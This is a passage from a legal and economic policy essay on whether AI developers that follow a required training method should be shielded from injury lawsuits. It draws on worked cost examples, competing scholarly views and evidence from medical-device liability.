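The last two rows show weaker kinds of protection, such as a rebuttable presumption. Suppose a presumption reduces the victims' chance of recovering to 40 percent. Staying with the required method then costs the developer $8 million. Switching costs $7 million if the presumption covers both methods, so the developer switches, but $10 million if it covers only the required method, so the developer stays. Whether a developer improves on the rule can therefore depend on whether it would keep the presumption after doing so.

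Full liability in the table means the developer pays for every accident, as it would under strict liability. A negligence rule that courts applied perfectly would give it an even stronger reason to switch to the newer method. Because that method costs less than the harm it prevents, a developer that used it would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. It would pay only the $5 million for the method, so it would switch as long as victims of the old method had more than a one in four chance of recovering damages.

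All of this assumes that the developer is allowed to switch. If the rule is an exact standard, switching is illegal with or without the shield. But the shield would still affect whether the developer asks the regulator for permission. Using the newer method would save a fully liable developer $10 million a year, while a shielded developer would spend $5 million more and so would have no financial reason to ask.

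### Damages that nobody can collect

A shield removes an incentive only if liability was providing one. Suppose the developer can pay at most A in damages. Under full liability, keeping the old method has an expected cost of 2 percent of A, while switching costs $5 million plus an expected 0.5 percent of A, so the developer switches only if A is more than about $333 million. A smaller developer would keep the old method with or without a shield. If victims recover only half the time, the threshold rises to about $667 million.

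Even the largest developers could not pay for the worst disasters. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and the risk is 2 percent if it does nothing. It can choose among three sets of precautions:

- basic precautions, which cost $10 million and reduce the risk to 1 percent;
- advanced precautions, which cost $50 million and reduce it to 0.5 percent;
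- comprehensive precautions, which cost $200 million and reduce it to 0.1 percent.

The comprehensive precautions are best for society. They cost $400 million including expected harm, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced precautions and $2.01 billion for the basic ones. Under strict liability, however, the developer would choose the basic ones. Because it can lose only its $5 billion, its total expected cost is $60 million with the basic precautions, $75 million with the advanced ones and $205 million with the comprehensive ones.

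Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant reason to adopt the advanced or comprehensive precautions, because they might persuade a jury that it was careful. The figures support this for the advanced precautions. If a court would accept them as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for them and no damages, which is less than the $60 million for the basic ones. But no liability rule limited to the developer's assets could make the comprehensive precautions worth their price, because the developer would expect to lose only $100 million even if it took no precautions.

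For disasters on that scale, a shield removes only a weak incentive, and preventing them depends mostly on regulation. This does not justify a shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444, because a large developer could probably pay for the smaller disasters it covered.

Liability is also weak if victims cannot prove what caused their injuries. In the worked example, the newer method would prevent three quarters of the accidents, so a victim could argue from the averages alone that it would probably have prevented theirs. That argument fails for a method that prevents fewer than half of the accidents, even if the method is well worth its cost.

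Ramakrishnan thinks courts would be more flexible than this. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. It is uncertain how many judges would apply this reasoning to a training method, but the reasoning could raise q considerably.

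A developer can also misjudge its own risk. If it believes the required method carries a 0.6 percent risk and the newer one 0.15 percent, it will expect switching to save $4.5 million in damages, less than the $5 million cost, so it will stay with the required method even under full liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that overestimate their models' safety. Liability does little to correct that mistake before an accident, whereas a mandatory rule applies to overconfident companies too.

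### How quickly a training rule falls behind

Some safety rules stay useful for a long time. Shavell mentions milk pasteurization, where regulators can fairly easily learn the right procedures. A rule about training AI models would probably become outdated much faster.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that pace, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years. After three years, the rule in the human-ratings example would apply to models very different from those its drafters had studied.

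METR's figure measures what models can do, not how well developers oversee them, and oversight methods may improve more slowly. But an old method can work less well as models become more capable, even if nobody invents a better one. A rater who can check work that would take a person an hour may be unable to check work that would take 27 hours, which the best public models can now sometimes complete. If raters start approving mistakes they cannot see, the required method becomes riskier.

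Suppose the probability of harm rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. A fully liable developer's expected damages double to $40 million, which gives it more reason to look for better precautions than the rule requires. A shielded developer still expects to pay nothing in damages.

A regulator could update the rule, and the majority in *Durnell* was satisfied that the EPA's powers to review pesticide labels dealt with this problem. But in the worked example, each year of delay costs society $10 million per developer, which is the harm the newer method would prevent minus the cost of the method. Shielded developers would also have a reason to lobby against an update, since it would require them to spend another $5 million a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a single agency may be more vulnerable to industry influence than many courts in different states.

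Courts can also take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle without producing new law. But liability can influence a developer before a court rules. A developer that expects a jury to ask in five years why it ignored a better method has a reason to adopt that method now.

### Reputation, customers and insurers

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because a company that injures people can lose customers, investors and employees even if it owes no damages. In the worked example, a developer with a full shield would still switch if an accident cost it more than about $333 million in lost business. If switching forfeited the shield, the loss would have to exceed about $667 million.

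Ramakrishnan quotes a review of empirical studies, which found that the reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than the damages do. A shield could weaken that deterrent. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, and the public often learns from them what a company knew. A shield that ends a case early can keep those documents private, leaving the public unable to tell whether the developer was careless or unlucky.

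Pressure from customers also does little to protect third parties. A hospital may pay more for a model that gives better medical advice, because bad advice would hurt its own patients. It has much less reason to pay more for a model that is harder for criminals to misuse against strangers, and those strangers can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't customers.

Insurers could put pressure on developers by charging more for outdated methods. A full shield would remove this pressure too, because an insurer that never has to pay for accidents has no reason to charge more for methods that make them more likely. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that it is unclear from public information how much liability insurance frontier developers have, and that insurers may find the largest risks impossible to price. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability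 of insurance to affect how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

Many people at AI companies also care about safety for its own sake. Ramakrishnan thinks it is a mistake to treat the companies as purely selfish, but equally unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. A shielded developer might therefore still switch, but it would be paying voluntarily while competitors that kept the old method saved $5 million a year.

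### The case for a shield

The traditional argument for a shield, which the Supreme Court accepted for medical devices in *Riegel*, is that regulators make better safety decisions than juries. Juries also judge knowing which risk turned out to matter. Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994), in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*, stress that drug safety needs centralized control and conclude that tort liability is generally inappropriate if a manufacturer has complied with federal drug law.

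Kevin Frazier makes a similar argument about AI in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Frazier argues that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways nobody intended, and that different rules in each state would be hardest on small companies. Frazier also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. That concern also counts against some shields, since a developer could have earned SB 3444's protection largely by publishing documents.

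A second argument is that liability can be wasteful if a regulator already controls the same decision. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the FDA requires a certain investment in safety, product liability raises prices and so reduces access to medicines, without increasing that investment. They would keep liability for fraud. Their argument works in the example above if the required method is the best one available. The developer could then respond to its $20 million in expected damages only by charging customers more, although victims would receive compensation. The argument no longer applies once a better method exists, because liability can then change what the developer does.

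Courts can also make mistakes that discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms whose products benefit society more than they benefit the firms themselves. The government can't subsidize these firms, and courts sometimes mistake safe ones for unsafe ones. Some safe firms therefore stay out of the market for fear of a wrong verdict. A regulator can encourage them to enter by examining them in advance and limiting the liability of those it judges safe.

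Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that a complete exemption is the best policy if the benefits to society are large enough. Otherwise, reducing damages is better than eliminating them. They suggest that a complete exemption might be right for vaccines and other drugs but not for airplanes.

AI models may well have large benefits that their developers cannot capture. Suppose a developer would earn $8 million a year from a model, before paying for the newer method or any damages, while the public would gain $100 million. Under full liability, the developer's cheaper option costs $10 million, so it doesn't release the model and the public gets nothing. With a full shield, it releases the model but keeps the old method. If victims recover half their losses on average, the developer releases the model and adopts the newer method, paying $7.5 million in total for the method and damages. With these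 figures, the developer would do both at any recovery rate between one third and 60 percent.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model does not cover the problem of outdated rules. In the model, the precaution already exists when the regulator examines the firm, and nobody invents a better one later. The exemption also goes to firms the regulator has judged safe. The model is therefore a stronger argument for protecting a developer whose system an agency has recently evaluated than for protecting every developer that follows a general rule.

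A shield can also lead more companies to adopt expensive oversight. Suppose the oversight method is voluntary, costs $15 million a year and cuts the risk from 4 percent to 2 percent. Adopting it is worthwhile for society because it prevents $20 million of expected harm. But if victims recover only half the time, the developer expects to pay $20 million without the method and $25 million with it, so it doesn't adopt the method. If adoption also earns a full shield, the developer pays only $15 million with the method, so it adopts it.

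An advantage of voluntary schemes, such as Ball's proposal for private certification, is that the shield gives developers a reason to adopt the method that qualifies for it. This matters less if the law already requires the method and the regulator can impose large fines. Once a developer has adopted the method, the shield removes its financial reason to go further.

### Whether liability discourages testing

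Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability for AI developers but thinks it has a serious side effect, which is that it tempts them not to study the dangers of their own products. A company that does this research creates evidence that its product causes harm, which helps victims prove their case, and evidence that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Companies in other dangerous industries face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test their products. AI developers in the United States face few such requirements, even though society depends heavily on them to discover what their models can do.

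The worked example can show the effect. Suppose that a developer using the required method suspects a problem, and that victims currently have a 40 percent chance of recovering. An internal study would cost $1 million and identify the newer method as the solution, but its findings would raise the victims' chance to 80 percent. The developer has three options:

- **It does no study.** It expects to pay $8 million in damages.
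- **It does the study and keeps the old method.** It expects to pay $17 million, including $16 million in damages.
- **It does the study and switches.** It expects to pay $10 million: $1 million for the study, $5 million for the method and $4 million in damages.

The developer saves money by not doing the study. But if it did the study and switched, the total cost to society, including the harm, would fall from $20 million to $11 million.

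A shield would remove the penalty for learning about risks, as its supporters can point out. But a full shield would not give the developer a reason to do the study, which would cost $1 million and save it nothing. A shield helps only if the developer already wants to investigate for some other reason, such as its reputation, and is deterred by fear of lawsuits.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. It disputes the idea that careful records are dangerous for the company that keeps them. In the example, a developer that did the study and switched would owe no damages if courts concluded from its records that it had taken reasonable care. It would then pay only $6 million, making the study its cheapest option. A developer's incentive to do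 the study therefore depends heavily on whether it trusts courts to reward a company that finds a problem and fixes it.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and should give independent parties the power to check that they do. The article does not propose a shield as the solution.

### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticized SB 3444, would move the law in the opposite direction. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous, so people who do them must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, compliance with a training requirement would be no defense. Frazier favored a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Weil (2025)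 replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil objects to negligence mainly because it depends on finding a precaution that the developer should have taken. Some harm may come from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent", in which case no such precaution exists.

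The worked example suggests another reason to take this objection seriously. If nobody had invented the newer method yet, a developer under strict liability would expect to pay $20 million a year. Having the method could save it $10 million of that, so it would have a good reason to fund the research. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as the required method was the best one known, and inventing a better one would only oblige it to spend $5 million more each year. In this respect negligence works much like a full shield, because it encourages developers to adopt known improvements but not to discover new ones.

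Ramakrishnan replies that negligence covers more than Weil allows. A court can find that a company was careless to release a product at all, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court recognized in 2014 for drugs too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A jury would probably be unsympathetic to a company that released a model knowing it could not control it.

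Strict liability also works badly if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, as in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil proposes changing tort law so that people can sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, when the developer can still pay. Suppose a developer's model could cause a $100 billion disaster that the developer could not pay for, and that smaller accidents with the same cause are ten times as common. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would make the developer bear the full expected cost of the disaster. However, the smaller accidents have to happen first, and a court would have to estimate how close each one came to something worse.

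Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to account for the benefits of AI. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although much of the benefit goes to other people. Weil would address this by subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular request. If a piece of code is usually harmless but criminals occasionally misuse it, a developer that must pay for every misuse has a reason to refuse everyone who asks for it.

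## What happened where liability was limited

No American law has yet shielded AI developers from ordinary injury suits, so nobody can measure how they would respond to such a law. The closest evidence comes from makers of medical devices and drugs, whose exposure to lawsuits has changed several times.

Economists have studied three outcomes: how many people a product injures, how quickly companies improve the products they already sell, and how many new products they bring to market. A shield could improve one outcome and worsen another, for example by giving patients more new devices while leaving the old ones unimproved. Critics of shields worry mostly about improvements to existing products, the outcome with the least direct evidence.

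### New devices after *Riegel*

The 2008 *Riegel* ruling protected devices with premarket approval from most state injury claims, but not devices with 510(k) clearance. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) used the ruling to test whether manufacturers respond to immunity. It compared the change in approvals for high-risk product categories, where protection from lawsuits should matter most, with the change for low-risk ones. Approvals increased more in the high-risk categories after *Riegel*, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had held some of these products back.

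This could be good or bad for patients. High-risk devices often treat very sick people, and companies may have started selling useful treatments they had been afraid to sell. Or they may have become more willing to sell products that were too dangerous. Distinguishing between these explanations would require injury rates per patient treated, not just approvals. The FDA also had to approve each device, which limited how careless a protected company could be.

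Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with *Riegel* shifting liability from manufacturers to physicians. Some of the pressure to prevent injuries may therefore have moved to doctors. Doctors can choose a different device or use the same one more carefully, but they can't redesign it.

Galasso and Luo (2024; journal version 2026) studied the same ruling in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, using data on 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They compared devices that needed premarket approval with cleared devices that had drawn more than 1,200 reports of injuries or malfunctions. After *Riegel*, the chance that a company faced major federal litigation over a product category in a given year fell by about 3 percentage points for the approved devices relative to the cleared ones.

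Galasso and Luo then used this drop to estimate how lawsuits affect new products. Their estimate implies that litigation lowers a company's yearly chance of applying to sell a new device by 141 percentage points, which cannot be taken literally because a probability cannot fall by more than 100. They also assume that *Riegel* affected new products only by reducing lawsuits, but companies may have responded to the protection itself.

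Multiplying the two estimates avoids that assumption and gives a more believable figure for the overall change. After *Riegel*, the yearly chance of an application rose by about 4 percentage points for approved devices relative to cleared ones. This fits Gentry and McMichael's result, although something else after 2008 could have contributed.

### Redesigns during lawsuits

Galasso and Luo mostly study what companies do after people sue them. They collected 37 groups of federal cases, with 215,483 individual claims against 16 of the companies. They compared each company's applications in a product category during litigation with its applications in other years, using categories without litigation to account for general trends.

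Litigation over a device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the sued company's chance of applying to sell a new device in the same category fell by about 40 percent. It recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. Competitors also applied less often in that category, but neither they nor the sued companies applied less often in other categories.

The companies' patenting did not slow, and the share of their patents that concerned safety rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.6 percent. They seem to have developed safer designs but waited to sell them. One likely reason is that a plaintiff may be able to use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. States differ on whether a jury may hear such evidence, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

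This is an argument for some kind of protection. In the human-ratings example, a developer sued by the injured user might delay switching to the newer training method because the switch could make the old one look like a mistake. A complete shield would remove that fear, but so would a much narrower rule that keeps evidence of later improvements from the jury.

Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation also seem to have been safer. The share of reported problems that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced afterward. The number of serious reports fell too. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have avoided using devices from these categories on their sickest patients, which would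 make the devices look safer than they were.

The threat of liability can also affect a company that nobody has sued. In an earlier study that Galasso and Luo summarize, medical device patents fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, compared with states that did not. A doctor who is less worried about lawsuits may be less interested in buying a device that prevents accidents. Galasso and Luo also cite a study of large American companies in the 1980s, which found that companies with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research and development. That is only a correlation, since companies with complicated products may have both higher premiums and larger research budgets. Still, both results count against the view that liability generally discourages innovation.

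### Injuries after devices lost a compliance defense

The most direct evidence on injuries comes from a change that removed companies' protection from liability. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studied types of devices that the FDA moved to a less regulated class. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, Class II devices typically need 510(k) clearance, and for most Class I devices the manufacturer only has to register its facility.

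According to Rogers, makers of many Class II devices had substantial protection from injury suits in the 1990s because the FDA had cleared the devices. Makers of Class I devices had no such protection, so when the FDA moved a device from Class II to Class I, its maker escaped review but lost a compliance defense. A move from Class III to Class II made review easier and left the defense in place.

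Rogers compared the devices that moved with similar devices that did not, using patents from 1976 to 2019 and injury reports from 1992 to 2019.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance defense | Kept | Lost |
| Device types that moved | 12 | 56 |
| Injuries | No consistent change, but possibly more hospitalizations | Hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent |
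| Innovation | Patents and new devices more than doubled | Patents rose by 62 percent, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Rose from about 0.1 a year per device type to about 0.7 | Rose by 72 percent |

Injuries fell where companies lost the defense, even though the FDA no longer reviewed the devices before sale. Patents emphasizing safety also became about twice as likely. Rogers attributes these changes mainly to liability and gives two pieces of evidence. First, safety improved more at large companies, which can pay damages, than at small ones, which can escape them through bankruptcy. Second, when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no compliance defense left to lose, and safety did not detectably change.

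These results support the prediction that a shield makes companies less careful, but they have several weaknesses:

- The FDA chose devices that had caused relatively few injuries. More dangerous devices might have become less safe without review.
- Serious injuries were rare. Deaths averaged only 0.2 a year per device type, so the estimated decline in deaths, 40 to 70 percent, is rough.
- The main injury figures do not account for how many people used each device. Rogers could adjust for this for only 15 of the 56 types, although the adjusted results were similar.
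- It is unclear how much protection the companies lost. The 56 moves came after 1996, the year in which the Supreme Court let design claims over a cleared device proceed in *Lohr*.

The defense ended at the same time as FDA review, so Rogers's main comparison cannot fully separate their effects. The 2015 group helps because those devices lost only the review, but they may have differed from the earlier devices in other ways.

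Rogers's findings are compatible with Philipson, Sun and Goldman's argument that liability raises prices without improving safety where the FDA already dictates investment in safety, because a 510(k) clearance dictates little of that investment. Medical procedures that used the devices moved to Class I became 32 percent cheaper even though the devices' makers faced more liability, probably because more companies were competing to sell the devices. That competition could have hidden any price increase caused by lawsuits.

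### Liability that falls on suppliers and doctors

Liability can do more harm than good when it falls on a company that earns little from a product and has little control over it. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, plaintiffs sued DuPont, which had supplied a material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market. Galasso and Luo found a large decline in implant innovation relative to technologies that the litigation did not affect. The suppliers' own polymer research did not change significantly.

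Vaccine makers had a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when several left the market. Galasso and Luo think the companies probably left because they earned too little from vaccines to justify the risk of lawsuits. In both cases, limiting liability could have kept useful products available. But the implant study covers one unusual increase in liability, and reducing ordinary liability would not necessarily have an equally large opposite effect.

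AI developers are also suppliers, because other companies build products on their models, and Ball fears that developers would be the easiest targets when those products injure someone. The comparison with DuPont is imperfect because a polymer supplier has no control over the shape of a jaw implant, whereas a developer's choice of training method strongly affects what every product built on its model will do. The implant study is therefore better evidence for protecting suppliers from liability for other companies' mistakes than for protecting them from liability for their own.

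Moving liability between companies and professionals can also have unexpected effects. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues compared prescription drug use in states with different laws on damages in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (2020). A higher risk of punitive damages was associated with more prescription drug use in states that did not cap damages for losses such as pain and suffering, but with less use in states that did.

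Helland and colleagues attribute this result to drug companies operating nationally while doctors practice locally. If one state moves liability from doctors to drug companies, its doctors have less to fear and may prescribe more. But they think a single state's law may matter too little to a national company for it to change its product. The study measures prescriptions, not injuries, so it does not show whether patients were better or worse off.

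An AI developer that sells the same model in all 50 states is in a similar position. One state's shield might barely change how the developer trains its models, but it would still prevent people injured in that state from recovering damages. A federal shield such as the RISE Act would probably affect the developer much more. That bill would also shift liability to the doctors and lawyers who use AI, who might respond by checking its answers more carefully or by using it less.

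### How far the findings apply to AI

For medical devices, there is moderate evidence that a liability shield brings more new products to market, and weaker evidence that it leads to more injuries. These effects may or may not carry over to AI, because the two industries differ in several ways.

The most important difference between medical devices and AI is that the FDA reviews high-risk devices before anyone can sell them. If a future study found that *Riegel* caused no additional injuries, that might be because the FDA kept dangerous products off the market. Under most AI bills proposed so far, a developer could get protection without comparable review, so a finding about devices would not apply.

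AI is also much newer. Rogers found that the effect of deregulation on safety depended on how long a type of device had existed. After a move from Class III to Class II, problems tended to become more severe for types less than about 30 years old and less severe for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. Companies and regulators learn how a product fails by watching people use it, and frontier AI models have been in wide use for only a few years. So Rogers's finding that liability can replace advance review for mature, low-risk devices does not mean that liability alone would be enough for AI.

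Rapid change also makes a shield riskier. A device company that sticks to its approved design may fall only slightly behind in three years, while in the human-ratings example three years is long enough for the required method to become outdated. But rapid change also makes slow lawsuits more harmful, because a developer that postponed improvements during seven years of litigation, as device makers seem to do, would be selling an obsolete product.

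Injuries from devices are also much easier to count. The FDA's public database received 10.7 million reports between 1997 and 2020. From 1999 to 2019, the agency also let some manufacturers report another 5.8 million events in summaries that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but unpublished ones did not, presumably because lawyers search the public database for potential cases.

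AI has no comparable database. The state laws on frontier models require developers to report critical safety incidents, but not every injury that follows from bad advice. If fewer victims and lawyers learn about a pattern of injuries, developers face less pressure from liability even without a shield. Removing a shield may therefore improve AI safety less than it seems to have improved device safety.

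Finally, the people injured by a device are usually the patients it was meant to help, and their doctors and hospitals can stop buying it. Another earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that news coverage of CT scanner accidents led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce radiation risk. Similarly, a user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor. Pressure from customers is weaker when AI harms third parties, who are often not the developer's customers.

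These differences suggest that a shield would probably harm safety more in AI than in medical devices, mainly because nobody reviews AI models the way the FDA reviews high-risk devices. This is an inference from how the two industries work, and no study has tested it.

### A more informative comparison

The human-ratings example raises the question of whether a protected company takes longer to adopt a safer method once one is known. Researchers could study this with existing FDA records. A company must file a supplement to its original application to change an approved device. Device makers filed 38,289 supplements between 1995 and 2020, and Galasso and Luo counted 3,421 that involved significant design changes.

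Researchers could measure how many months each company takes to apply for permission to fix a common type of component after a published study or a competitor's recall reveals a problem with it. They could compare makers of approved devices with makers of high-risk cleared devices, before and after 2008. If *Riegel* made companies less careful, the makers of approved devices should have become slower relative to the others. Researchers could also compare injuries per patient, using insurance claims to count how many patients used each device.

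Comparing states would probably not work for AI, because developers sell the same models nationwide. It would be better to compare a single developer's products, some protected from liability and some not. If Congress passed the RISE Act, for example, a developer would be protected when a doctor relied on its medical product but not when a patient used its ordinary chatbot. Researchers could ask both products the same medical questions every month, before and after the law took effect, and record how long the developer took to correct known errors in each.

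Even this comparison would be flawed if both products ran on the same model, because an improvement that the developer made for patients would also reach doctors, and the shield would seem harmless. Researchers would have to focus on precautions that the developer adds to each product separately, such as filters and additional medical training. They would also need usage and injury figures for each product, which developers do not currently have to publish.

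## Protecting compliance without freezing the method

A legislature can protect developers that follow a required training method without locking them into it, but the law must let them switch to a better method without losing protection and leave them a reason to switch. Existing laws on drugs, medical devices and cybersecurity offer several ways to allow the switch. Preserving the incentive is harder, because under a complete shield the cheaper method is more profitable even if switching is easy.

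### Protecting any method that is at least as safe

The simplest change is to define the protected conduct by its result. A developer would keep its protection if it used the required method or any other method it could show was at least as safe.

The FDA already does this for some laboratory tests. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), in the eCFR, lets a company add an alternative test of a drug's purity or strength if the test gives "the same or increased assurance" as the approved one. The company only has to describe the change in its next annual report.

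Proving that a training method is at least as safe would be much harder. A purity test measures one known quantity, while a training method can affect how a model answers any question. The FDA acknowledges this problem for medical devices that use generative AI, which it says may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual approach of testing a representative sample (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

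Rare errors make this worse. Suppose a model trained with the old method gives a dangerous answer to 4 in every 200,000 medical questions, and a model trained with the newer method to 1 in every 200,000. On a test of 10,000 questions, both models would probably make no dangerous errors. To have a good chance of showing that the newer method is safer, the developer would need to test each model on several hundred thousand questions, and somebody would have to check the answers.

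The law also has to specify who judges the proof. A developer takes a risk by switching methods if a court will judge the proof after an accident, but has to wait if an agency must judge it in advance. Independent testers might be quicker, but developers would probably pay them. NTIA reports that The Future Society warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

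### Switching first and notifying the regulator afterwards

*Wyeth v. Levine* turned on an FDA regulation that lets drug companies strengthen a warning before the agency has approved the new text. The same regulation covers changes in how companies make drugs, and it sorts them by risk:

- **Major changes**, which have a substantial potential to harm the drug's quality, need approval first.
- **Moderate changes** can usually go ahead 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.
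- **Certain improvements** can go ahead as soon as the FDA receives the application. They include stronger warnings and new methods or controls that give "increased assurance" of the drug's quality.
- **Minor changes** go in the annual report.

A drug company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes the drug, and the FDA can order it to stop distribution if the agency later rejects the change. An AI law would need similar safeguards, because a change meant to improve a model can make it worse.

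Deciding which category a change belongs in is difficult. Extra medical testing, or a filter that catches dangerous answers, resembles the improvements that a drug company can make immediately. Replacing training on human ratings altogether could change the model's behavior in many ways, so a regulator that copied the drug rule would probably call it a major change. The developer would then have to wait for approval, as it would under an exact standard. A legislature could avoid this by giving replacements a 30-day period too, but the review would be less thorough.

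Permission to switch methods does not always give the developer a reason to switch. It is enough if the law has no preemption clause and no shield, because the developer can no longer argue that federal law stopped it from doing better. But a clause like the one in *Durnell* might still block a claim that the developer should have done more, and a complete shield certainly would.

### Approving a plan for later changes

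The FDA also lets companies get approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. The agency calls these predetermined change control plans and accepted them as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorized them in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a company does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with its approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the change, so a company cannot sell an unsafe device on the promise of fixing it later.

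The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain:

1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for developing and testing the changes, including the results that the new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease in people who had it and ruling it out in people who did not, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. This is a working example of the "at least as safe" test, though for a device that answers a single question.

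The main weakness is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, and altering the plan generally requires a new review. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". In the human-ratings example, a plan approved three years earlier could not have named a method that nobody had invented. It could have described a test that any new method must pass, but that would be less specific than the FDA prefers. The EU's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a company defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

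Few companies use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, studied AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 percent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues could not identify the reasons. Some companies may have been waiting for the FDA's final guidance, which came out only in December 2024.

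The FDA also does not treat it as a violation if a company never makes the changes in its approved plan, so a shielded developer could obtain a plan and never use it. But if a company makes a planned change without running the promised tests, its device would generally be illegal to sell, and an injured patient might be able to bring a parallel claim.

The FDA is considering how to handle changes to medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper with options ranging from having the company keep its own records of changes to requiring FDA authorization before each one. Many of these devices run on another company's model, so they can change when that company updates it. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval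 in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit AI training, where much of the evidence appears only in use, but it would weaken the case for a shield, because the agency would have settled less before the product went on sale. The discussion paper is not binding, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### Automatic updates and expiry dates

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity defense deals with outdated rules by requiring companies to keep up with security frameworks as they change. The law, in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies a complete defense to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a company must have and comply with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. These frameworks include several NIST publications and the ISO 27000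 standards. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has one year to conform to the new version.

The legislature therefore does not have to amend the law each time security practice improves. The program must also suit the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and "the cost and availability of tools" that improve security. A victim could cite that last factor to argue that a cheap new tool had made an old program inadequate, even before a framework required the tool.

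But the defense is only as current as the frameworks. Suppose an AI law copied it, and a standards body took two years to endorse the newer training method. A developer would then have another year to catch up, so it could keep using the old method for three years and stay protected. In the worked example, delay costs society $10 million a year, so three years would cost $30 million per developer. A company can also get more than a year to catch up. If it follows a combination of frameworks and two of them change, its year starts with the later revision, so revisions in January and November would give it 22 months to adopt the first.

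An expiry date works even if no standards body acts. The legislature could protect a required method for two years, after which the protection would lapse unless the regulator reviewed the evidence and renewed it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act similarly puts a three-year limit on its preemption clause. Because delay could end their protection, developers would have a reason to give the regulator evidence quickly. But a regulator under pressure might renew the protection without looking closely at the evidence, or let it lapse for a method that was still the best available.

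### Losing protection for known risks

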